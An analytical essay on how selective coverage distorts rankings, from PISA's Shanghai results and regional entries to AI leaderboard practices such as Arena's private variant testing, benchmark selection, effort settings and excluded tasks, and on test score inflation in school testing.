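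Loveless (2013), in *Attention OECD-PISA*, noticed that the OECD reported only 108,056 children aged 15 in Shanghai, a city of about 24 million, where he expected at least 230,000. The reported number had also fallen from 112,000 in 2009, although the city was gaining about half a million residents a year. He concluded that officials were counting only children with a Shanghai hukou. "This is not a sampling problem," he wrote, because even a perfect random sample cannot include children who are missing from the list it is drawn from.

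Schleicher, in *Are the Chinese cheating in PISA or are we cheating ourselves?*, answered that PISA covered migrants in Shanghai exactly as it did elsewhere, and that the barriers to schooling had "long changed". Two weeks later, in *Response to the Brookings Institution Attack on PISA*, he and Marc Tucker (2013) wrote that the count of 15-year-olds included everyone that age who had lived in the city for at least six months, whatever their household registration (hukou). They reported that middle schools, which migrants could attend, supplied 44% of the sample. Migrants made up more than 26% of the students tested in 2012, close to the 28% of residents who had no Shanghai hukou. They attributed the small number of teenagers to the city's very low birth rate and to its attracting mostly adults of working age.

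Zhang Minxuan, who ran PISA in Shanghai, added that migrant students had averaged 594 in mathematics, 555 in reading and 565 in science. Asia Society's *Shanghai Responds to School Ranking Cheating Allegations* reports him saying that these averages beat the second-placed country's in each subject.

If more than a quarter of the tested students were migrants, Loveless was wrong that Shanghai counted only children with a local hukou. His January 2014 reply makes a more careful argument that is harder to answer. He wrote that the hukou system reduces the number of migrant teenagers before anyone draws a sample, because some children never leave their villages and others go back before high school.

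To show how unusual Shanghai was, he compared 64 PISA participants. On average, 15-year-olds made up 1.29% of the population, which would mean about 296,000 in Shanghai. The reported number was 37% of that, the lowest percentage for any participant. The United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreigners, was next lowest at 46%.

Shanghai has few births, so ageing countries are a fairer comparison than the world average. In Germany and Japan, 15-year-olds made up about 0.97% of the population. At that rate Shanghai would have had 223,000 of them, still twice the reported number. An influx of workers without children could explain part of the remaining gap. But the hukou rules are one reason workers come without their children, so the two explanations overlap.

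Both sides also used 2010 census data. Tucker and Schleicher pointed out that Shanghai had more 15-year-olds than children of any age from 6 to 14, which one would not expect if 15-year-olds were leaving in large numbers. Loveless used figures from the geographer Kam Wing Chan that separated children by household registration, or hukou. Among children without a Shanghai hukou, there were less than 40% as many 14-year-olds as one-year-olds. The number started to rise again at 15, when young people from the countryside began arriving to look for work. Their arrival would explain the extra 15-year-olds without showing that migrant pupils stayed in school.

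Chan's figures don't prove an exodus either. Loveless himself warned that they compare children of different ages in a single year. The one-year-olds were born after a decade of rapid migration to the city, so they would have outnumbered the 14-year-olds even if no family had sent a child away.

The OECD's own economists gave Loveless some support. Their 2013 survey of China, quoted in the Brookings Institution's *Lessons from the PISA-Shanghai Controversy* (2014), found that migrants' children in Shanghai could attend only vocational high schools. PISA tests students in vocational schools, so this rule alone would not have kept migrants' children out of the sample, but it gave their families a reason to leave. Schleicher had also shifted by March 2014, when he told British MPs that because of hukou "some children" still could not get into high school in Shanghai (House of Commons Education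 Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014).

### What a coverage rate can settle

Much of the argument was about one number, the coverage rate. The OECD calculates it as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{15-year-olds represented by the tested students}}{\text{all 15-year-olds living in the country or region}}$$

In December 2013, Schleicher said Shanghai's coverage was 79%. Three months later he told Parliament it was 73%, and the transcript contains no explanation for the difference. By either figure, at least a fifth of the 15-year-olds known to live in the city were not represented, compared with about a tenth in most OECD countries.

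The coverage rate doesn't measure how many children hukou had kept out of the city, because those children are in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The rate can even rise when children leave. At 79% coverage, Shanghai's sample represented about 85,400 of its 108,056 teenagers. If 10,000 of the others had moved back to their home provinces, coverage would have risen to 87%, although the sample would have represented no more students than before.

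Even so, PISA's sampling was probably sound, and Shanghai's score probably described the teenagers in its schools fairly. The Brookings report accepts that nothing was wrong with the sampling technique. It criticizes the OECD for praising Shanghai as a model of equal opportunity in reports on equity that never mentioned hukou.

Schleicher replied to the MPs that even the child of a room cleaner in Shanghai outperformed the child of a professional in the West. Comparing children from similar homes is a sensible way to adjust for poverty, but it doesn't remove the effect of hukou. The poor migrant children who were still in Shanghai at 15 may have had more settled or more determined parents than those who had left, and we can't know from PISA how the children who left would have done.

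### Teenagers who are not in school

Shanghai is far from the only place where the sample leaves out many teenagers. PISA's target population includes only 15-year-olds who attend school in grade 7 or above. Someone who has dropped out, or is still in grade 6, does not count as excluded, so the 5% limit on exclusions does not apply. The OECD's figures for 2018 show how little the two rates have to do with each other:

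| | Exclusion rate | Coverage of all 15-year-olds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 2.7% | 99% |
| Sweden | 11.1% | 86% |
| United States | 3.8% | 86% |
| B-S-J-Z (China) | 3.2% | 81% |
| Mexico | 1.2% | 66% |
| Jordan | 0.5% | 54% |
| Baku (Azerbaijan) | 2.0% | 46% |

Sweden's result represented a much larger share of its teenagers than Jordan's did, even though Sweden broke the exclusion rule by a wide margin and Jordan easily met it. These coverage rates are approximate because the counts of students and residents can come from different sources. The Netherlands, for example, had a coverage rate of 101% in 2012.

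Low coverage also distorts trends, sometimes to a country's disadvantage. Indonesia's coverage rose from 63% in 2012 to 85% in 2018, so about a quarter of the teenagers represented in 2018 came from a group the earlier test would have missed. If these students scored 50 points below the others, they lowered the national mean by about 13 points. Indonesia could have taught its students as well in 2018 as in 2012 and still appeared to decline because more teenagers were in school.

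Even if China tested every province, the results would still miss children who had dropped out. Loveless cites research that put cumulative dropout rates in rural Chinese junior high schools at between 17% and 31% from 2007 to 2013. Schleicher's encouraging results from poor provinces, which the OECD has not released, would also cover only the children still in school.

### When partial coverage has a practical cause

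Argentina's 2015 result also covered only one city, but the country had tried to take part as a whole. Its sample represented only 55% of its 15-year-olds, compared with 80% in 2012 and 81% in 2018. Nearly a third of the students enrolled in eligible grades were not represented. The OECD therefore left Argentina out of its comparisons and reported a result for the capital, Buenos Aires, alone. Even if nobody picked the capital for its high scores, a reader who took its result for Argentina's would make the same mistake as one who took Shanghai's for China's.

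Because of the war, Ukraine held the 2022 test in only 18 of its 27 regions, and coverage fell to 63.9% from 86.7% in 2018, according to the OECD. The OECD showed the gap in the entry's name, "Ukrainian regions (18 of 27)". The 2025 test covered 17 regions, so even the two labelled results don't describe quite the same population.

The OECD's 2025 tables also include Dushanbe for Tajikistan and the Kurdistan Region for Iraq. Azerbaijan now appears under its own name, but in 2018 only its capital, Baku, took part, so a trend based on those two results would compare a city with a country.

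The OECD does not always label a result to show that regions are missing. In 2018, Saudi Arabia left out Najran and Jizan, two regions with 7.6% of its eligible students, and the OECD still listed the result as Saudi Arabia's. The United States result leaves out Puerto Rico, as Schleicher often points out.

### The case for testing regions anyway

A region can be worth measuring in its own right. Many regions run their own schools, and some are larger than the countries listed beside them. In 2018 Macao had 4,300 15-year-olds and the United States had 4.1 million, but each had one line in the table. In its report on that round, the OECD acknowledged that the four Chinese regions are "far from representing China as a whole", but noted that each is about the size of a typical OECD country and that incomes there are well below the OECD average. A minister who wants to know what schools can achieve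 on a modest budget may find results from such regions more useful than a national mean.

The comparison is fairest when other countries also report regional results. A British MP complained to Schleicher that it made no sense to compare Shanghai with the whole United Kingdom. Schleicher said the choice of a meaningful unit was "open to question or debate" and that he had encouraged the UK to collect separate data for London. He expected London to score higher than the rest of the country but still far below Shanghai.

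Tucker and Schleicher also conceded that Shanghai probably represents the peak of Chinese education, not the average. Its score still shows that a school system with more than 100,000 teenagers of PISA age can reach a level that no whole country had reached, though hukou makes it harder to tell how much the schools contributed.

Refusing partial results also has a drawback, because it would have left Ukraine with no published score during the war and Argentina with none for 2015. A region's participation can also be a first step towards testing the whole country. That was the hope for China in 2019, when The PIE News' *China's PISA not representative, say experts* quoted a statement that the national ministry was piloting PISA "in preparation for fuller participation across China". The next Chinese results, published seven years later, covered the same four regions.

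## Who decides which AI results are counted?

Nobody has proved that the Chinese government compared scores from several provinces before it let the OECD publish Shanghai's. The rules of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, let developers make this kind of choice. A company can enter unreleased versions of a model under hidden names, see how each one scores and release whichever it likes, and the public never sees the other scores.

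Few people outside the industry paid attention to this practice until April 2025, when Meta launched a model called Llama 4 Maverick.

### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance for its price and cited a score of 1,417 on LMArena (now Arena) for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second, but Meta had released a different version for public download.

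LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, each a comparison between two models' answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than other models', with frequent emoticons. With "style control", a setting that adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental model dropped from second place to fifth. A week after the launch, the released version was in 32nd place. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the 30-place gap between the two versions makes the difference look larger than it was.

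In a statement reproduced by the AI blogger Simon Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. LMArena also promised to tighten its rules.

Meta's label included the word "experimental", and the OECD's label "B-S-J-Z (China)" included the initials of the four regions tested, but many readers overlooked these details. The Chinese case is milder in one respect, because the four regions are part of China, whereas Meta's users could not get the model that had received the score.

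### Twenty-seven hidden entries

At the end of the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that the experimental Maverick was probably one of many versions Meta had tried. The researchers combined several sets of records covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find hidden models, they collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

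Models sometimes give wrong answers about their origin, so the count is approximate, but LMArena did not dispute it in its published reply. Circumstantial evidence also suggests that parallel testing began before the Llama launch. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different experimental Gemini model took the lead a day later. Google is very unlikely to have developed the second Gemini model in the week after the first one appeared.

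Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on Arena. The paper discloses this and says that the project began when the Cohere team noticed how rarely one of its models appeared in battles. Cohere therefore had something to gain from the criticism, and LMArena had something to gain from rejecting it.

LMArena denied favouring anyone in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they develop more. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

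The nine tests weaken the charge that Cohere was shut out. But four of them were experiments for the paper, and the researchers found no private models from academic labs. LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants. That suggests the existing policy had not made this clear, which would have given an advantage to companies that already knew.

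### How lucky is the best of 27?

If a developer enters 27 copies of the same model, the copies get slightly different scores because different users vote on them with different requests. The highest score is probably too high.

How much too high depends mostly on the number of votes, $n$. For a model whose opponents are about as strong as it is, and ignoring ties, the Bradley-Terry formula behind Arena's scores gives a standard error of roughly

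$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 equally good variants will on average score 2 standard errors above its true level.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
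| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In LMArena's top ten from July 2025, 63 points separated first place from tenth, so an undeserved 22 points could move a model up several places. LMArena's own simulation, run on real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the gain grows very slowly as a developer adds variants and shrinks as votes come in.

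The Cohere team also tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 it entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the scores are not meaningfully different because their margins of error overlap. The margins do overlap, and with a standard error of 11 points, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. But anyone allowed to keep only the better score would still have moved up the table without improving the model.

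### A lucky score or a better model?

In practice, some variants are better than others. The same team entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which it had found about equally good in its own tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so users probably preferred the first version.

How much of a winner's lead is luck then depends on how much the variants differ. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true strengths and $\sigma$ the standard error of their scores. The scores as a whole have a standard deviation of $S = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$. If $c$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group is expected to lead (2.00 for 27 variants), its lead over the average variant is

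$$c\,S = \underbrace{c\,\frac{\tau^2}{S}}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{S}}_{\text{luck}}$$

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper puts the gain at about 100 points from only 10 variants. LMArena objected that such figures depend entirely on how far apart the simulated variants are, and that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily.

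For 20 variants, $c$ is 1.87, so a gain of 50 points implies that $S$ is about 27. With 1,000 votes per variant, $\sigma$ would be 11. About 8 of the 50 points would then come from luck, and the other 42 from picking a version that voters really liked better. So LMArena is right that luck is a minor part of the larger figure. The gain could still be large if variants differ that much, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

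New votes gradually remove the part of the excess that came from luck. If LMArena pools old and new votes, a lucky excess of 22 points after 1,000 votes shrinks to 11 after 1,000 more and to about 2 after 9,000 more. The 42 points did not come from luck, so they would remain however many people voted.

LMArena defends this kind of selection. Its note says that helping developers select the best model is part of a benchmark's job, and in a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, it called optimizing for people's preferences "a positive thing". That seems fair if the developer releases the winning version and the reader wants to know which chatbot people like. The argument is weaker if the reader takes the score as a measure of general ability, because a version can win votes with longer answers and emoticons. It also assumes that every developer chooses from several versions. In another of the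 paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose the best of several entries while the rival had only one.

Leaving rejected model variants off a leaderboard is only partly comparable to reporting scores from selected regions. If China had tested twelve provinces and published only the best result, a score for China should still have described the children in the other eleven. A rejected variant usually reaches no users, so leaving it out doesn't misrepresent the model that people can use, once that model has enough fresh votes.

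Readers don't see how many attempts a developer made. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) proposes a footnote on the top model listing how many variants its developer tested and what each of them scored. Together with the number of votes, this would let a reader estimate how much of a new score is due to luck, much as an exclusion rate lets a reader of PISA results estimate how far a mean might be off.

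### Who gets the votes?

Arena's operators also decide which models appear in battles. In the data the researchers sampled, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this makes the site more enjoyable for users.

Extra votes make a score more precise but do not by themselves raise it. Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles involving models that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. PISA weights its students in a similar way. Arena's weighting widens the margin of error for many models.

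However, weights cannot give developers equal access to users' requests. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer sees every request sent to it. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source ones shared 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models make up 40.9%, not 8.8%, and that the researchers had forgotten models such as Llama. The paper's two groups add up to 38.6%, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

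Developers can train on those requests, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. To see how much such data might help, the Cohere team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixes of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one.

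| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve. The researchers concluded that the gain was specific to Arena.

LMArena answered that ArenaHard, which has no human voters and a fixed set of questions, is not the Arena. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's. But that figure comes from models trained in the usual ways, and the correlation might be weaker for a model trained on Arena data. If the whole gain carried over to human voters, it would amount to about 200 points, which is hard to believe.

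MMLU may also be the wrong second test. Practice with real users' requests could make a model better at answering such requests, and a multiple-choice exam would not detect that. I would want human voters to compare the three models on requests from outside Arena before calling the improvement fake.

### Models that disappear

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, most of them without any announcement. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, a fairly modest difference. The secrecy was harder to defend, and LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

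A country that leaves PISA has no new result, but a retired model's old battles on Arena still affect the scores of the models it was compared with. This matters if users' requests change. Russian accounted for 1% of requests in April 2023 and 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired early may have been tested on hardly any Russian.

The researchers simulated the problem with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one kind but only 20% on the other. When the researchers retired D and then shifted the mix of tasks, the final ranking differed from the one they got when D stayed. Real models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so the distortion on Arena is probably smaller. But the simulation shows that more votes alone would not correct it.

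### What Arena changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended five reforms. Arena should publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit the number of variants (the paper suggests three at a time). It should also retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions, choose battles to reduce uncertainty, and list every model it removes.

Arena has adopted the last of these. It has also dealt with part of the sampling problem by weighting battles. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated maximum. Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant before the test is finished. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test and Arena will publish the score.

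A score now carries a "preliminary" label if it includes votes from before the model's release. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had proposed this label only for models whose developers tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and would have removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers every model tested anonymously and then released, but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are "enough" to remove the label. Arena can also drop early votes altogether. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

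The rules would now catch a case like Maverick's. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if they differ. The policy protects readers fairly well against ranked models they can't get, but much less well against a result that is the highest of an unknown number of scores.

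### Which benchmarks does a developer report?

Developers can run most benchmarks themselves and choose which results to publish, without a leaderboard's permission. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many well-known benchmarks. It also advertised that a smaller model, Llama 4 Scout, could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Two days later, The Decoder reported results from Fiction.live, which tests how well models understand long stories. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6% of questions correctly and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

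Selecting which benchmarks to report can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose each model has an even chance of winning each of 20 benchmarks. Each will win about ten. If the developer of one model reports only its wins, readers see about ten wins and no losses, even though every reported number is correct.

PISA gives countries less freedom to choose which results are published than AI developers have. The OECD publishes science, reading and mathematics together, so the Chinese entry's second place in reading appeared alongside its first places in the other two subjects. However, a missing benchmark result is easier to replace than a missing PISA result, because anyone with access to the model can run the test.

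Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later described a more serious kind of selection. He told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. That would be like sending a country's best mathematicians to the mathematics test and its best readers to the reading test. LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. When Llama 4 launched, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

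### Which setting stands for the model?

Even an independent tester with a fixed list of benchmarks has to decide how to run the model. Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much text they generate while working on a problem. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings. The scores on its Intelligence Index ranged from 58 to 66, and the highest setting used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest. The last step, from "xhigh" to "max", added one point and raised the cost from $2.72 to $3.76 per task.

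Many first-place models lead by less than these eight points. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first, nearly 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026, also at its highest setting. Someone who runs it at a lower setting to save money can't assume it would still come first.

The results for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, show why. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports its scores on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Opus 5 took the top three places at its three highest effort settings, but at medium it scored 1,470, behind the 1,505 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. More effort doesn't always help. On another version of the Intelligence Index, the best entry that Artificial Analysis listed for Fable 5.1 used the xhigh setting,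 not max.

Every country's students get the same two hours for the main PISA test. For AI models, an equal limit might be a cap on tokens or spending, but models differ in how they use both, and a cap that suits one could stop another before it finishes. Ranking each model at its best setting is consistent and shows what models can do at their limit, but many readers want to know what they will get for a given price. Listing the settings separately, as Artificial Analysis does, serves both groups better than a single entry would.

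Sometimes another model answers part of the test. Claude Fable 5 has safety guardrails that block some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, explains that testers could count a blocked task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis passed blocked tasks to Opus, which handled roughly 8% of the tasks. If all tasks counted equally and Opus solved every task it received, counting those tasks as failures would have lowered Fable's score by about 8 points and moved it out of first place.

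Customers who switch on the same fallback also get answers from Opus, so the combined score describes a product they can use. It describes Fable's own abilities less well, and a school would call it cheating if one student answered for another. In a sense, the two scores have different target populations, since the combined score covers the tasks that customers bring, while Fable's own score covers the tasks that Fable will attempt.

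The scaffold, the software around the model, can matter as much as the effort setting. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a major upgrade of its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, after which scores improved significantly. Epoch re-tested key models and removed the older results from its default graph, because comparing results from before and after the upgrade would have attributed gains from the upgrade to the models. Epoch also reports results with Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their models.

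The fairest choice of scaffold is unclear. A model tested without its usual tools is much like a dyslexic Danish student tested without a reading aid, but a developer can also build tools that help mainly with the benchmark.

Even the rule for identifying a model's answer can move it up the leaderboard. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a valid reply to a multiple-choice question. Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, although neither model had changed. The old rule had penalized Scout far more for its phrasing, so the comparison was unfair even though the same rule applied to every model.

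### Tasks that testers leave out

Of these choices, dropping tasks from a benchmark is the most like excusing students from a school test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The model edits the code, and a program runs tests to check whether the problem is fixed. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. Some need network access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating.

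Developers have also left out tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later repaired the rest and began using all 500. Epoch excluded 3.2% of the tasks, OpenAI 4.6% and Anthropic 2.2%, all within PISA's 5% limit on exclusions, which Catalonia exceeded.

The arithmetic is the same as for students. A model that solves 400 of 500 problems scores 80%. If it failed all 16 problems that Epoch drops, its score rises to 82.6% (400 of 484) with no change in what it can do. On a 477-problem version, under the same assumption, it would score 83.9%. Near the top of a leaderboard, a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points can move a model several places.

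The real effect of Epoch's choice is almost certainly smaller. At least one model run elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16 missing problems, so most of them can be solved. Epoch also recalculated a published result for GPT-5 Mini without the dropped problems, and the score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Schools mostly excuse students who would have done badly, but a task that needs the internet may be easy or hard, so leaving it out could even lower a model's score.

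It also matters whether every model is tested on the same problems. Epoch uses the same 484 problems for every model in its own table, so the omission could shift all the scores without changing the order much. Artificial Analysis omits a larger share of CritPt, a science benchmark, using only a hard subset of 40 of its 70 tasks, which lowers every model's score. A comparison can mislead when it puts a developer's result on 477 tasks next to a rival's on 500. PISA has this problem in every round, because each country excludes a different share of its students.

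The disagreement over the benchmark, at least, can be settled afterwards because SWE-bench Verified is public. Anyone who can get the 16 problems to run can add them back and check whether the ranking changes.

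## When does preparing for a school test stop improving what it measures?

The cases so far have been about students, regions, models or tasks that a score leaves out. A score that leaves nothing out can still mislead if teachers have spent the year preparing students for that particular test. Much preparation improves the skill being tested, so a class that spends the spring on fractions should do better on a fractions test. But scores sometimes rise more than the skill the test is meant to measure, which researchers call score inflation.

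### Why scores can rise faster than skills

A test covers a small part of a subject, but readers take the result as a measure of the whole. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, has studied score inflation since around 1990. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015), he blames it on how tests sample the subject, because the samples are usually sparse and predictable from year to year.

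His examples from New York show how predictable a test can be. Over three years, the state's eighth-grade mathematics test covered only 58% of the official standards, the skills that students should learn. One standard, about the angles that intersecting lines make, came up six times in four years, while another, about representing numerical information in different ways, never did. Of 12 items on percentages, 11 followed one of two patterns.

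Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics and students have mastered half of each. The test always covers the same four. Teachers notice, and move lessons from the other six topics to those four. Mastery rises to 70% in the tested topics and falls to 45% in the rest. The test score rises by 20 points, to 70, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 5 points, to 55 (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45).

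More generally, let $w_k$ be the importance of topic $k$ in the subject, $t_k$ its weight on the test, and $\Delta_k$ the change in students' mastery of it. Then

$$\text{inflation} = \sum_k (t_k - w_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The formula gives 15 points for this example. It gives zero if the test's weights match the importance of the topics, or if mastery of every topic changes by the same amount. The second case explains why a narrow test can work well for years when nobody cares much about the result. Teachers then have no reason to favour the tested topics, so mastery of those topics changes along with mastery of the rest.

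In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader version of this argument, now known as Campbell's law. He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana earned money according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could still be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence.

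### Which kinds of preparation produce real gains?

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed a classification of test preparation in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*. The table follows Koretz's later account of the classification.

| Kind of preparation | What teachers do | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More or better teaching | Spend more time on lessons, work harder or find better methods | A real gain, at least up to a point |
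| Reallocation | Move time towards the topics that the test emphasizes | Real if those topics deserved more time, inflated if other important topics suffer |
| Coaching | Drill students in question formats, scoring rules and test-taking tricks | Usually inflated, or no effect |
| Cheating | Supply or change answers | Inflated |

In the ten-topic example of reallocation, students really did master 70% of the four tested topics, and the error came from treating those topics as representative of the subject. Coaching can make the score wrong even for a tested topic. In New York, four of the five items on comparing numbers in scientific notation gave students four numbers of the form $3.2 \times 10^5$ and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell students to pick the one with the largest raised number, breaking ties by the number in front. Students would then get the item right without knowing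 what an exponent is.

Some coaching makes a score more accurate. If a test's format is so strange that students who know the material get the answer wrong, practising the format removes that error. Shifting teaching time between topics can also be good, since schools may have been spending too much time on minor ones. So to separate real gains from inflated ones, someone has to measure the skill in another way, because a list of what teachers did is not enough.

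### How an audit test works

An audit test is a second test of the same skill, one that nobody has prepared for. If students gain 20 points on the prepared test and 5 on the audit test, up to 15 points of the first gain may be inflation. The ten-topic example would produce these numbers if the audit test drew equally on all ten topics.

The estimate depends on both tests measuring the same skill. If the audit test covered only the six neglected topics, scores would fall by 5 points and inflation would appear to be 25 points, which is too high. If it covered the same four topics as the prepared test in a new format, scores would rise by 20 points and inflation would appear to be zero. An audit test can also differ from the curriculum for reasons unrelated to preparation. For these reasons, 15 points is a possible maximum in the example, and researchers look for large gaps between tests with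 very similar purposes.

Kentucky came close to the ideal comparison in the early 1990s. Its legislature had required the new state test to follow the same framework as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students and has no consequences for them or their schools. The state test carried rewards and penalties for schools. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test, but not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Differences in the material covered can't easily explain gaps that large.

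### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), the first empirical study of score inflation, examined third-graders in a large, poor urban district in the United States that had changed tests. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and switched to a similar one from a different series in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 students in 36 randomly chosen schools.

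The scores are in grade equivalents, which compare students with the national median for each month of school. For third-graders in spring, 3.7 is average, and each 0.1 is one school month. The table gives the score of the median school.

| | Mathematics | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986, old test, official result | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test, official result | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test, official result | 4.3 | 3.1 |
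| 1990, old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

The official mathematics results dropped when the test changed, then recovered fully within three years, rising from 3.7 to 4.3. But on the old test, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. When the researchers converted the old test's 1990 result to more recent national norms, it came to 3.7, six months below the official result. Preparation for the old test may have inflated the 1986 scores too, or students may have become worse at mathematics. Either way, the official rise was not a general improvement in mathematics.

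The reading results are less clear. Scores on the old test also fell by four months, but scores on the new one never recovered from their initial drop, so by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both. Any preparation teachers gave students for the new reading test had little visible effect.

To check whether students simply didn't try on a test given by researchers, Koretz and colleagues gave a sample of students a parallel form of the district's current test, with different items of the same kind. The scores were within one school month of the official ones. Students were therefore probably trying, and teachers had probably not just drilled the exact items, although only about 135 students took part and extra practice could have hidden a small effect.

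The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as the district's but in other formats, including open-ended questions. Because these formats might be harder for everyone, they first calibrated the test in two other districts that were not preparing students for the official test. The district's students still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than they had on the official test.

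*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study identifies neither the district nor the tests. This is a fair complaint, because outsiders can't check the result. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and they report that another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. School officials have little to gain from a study that might find their progress to be fake, which helps explain why there are so few such studies.

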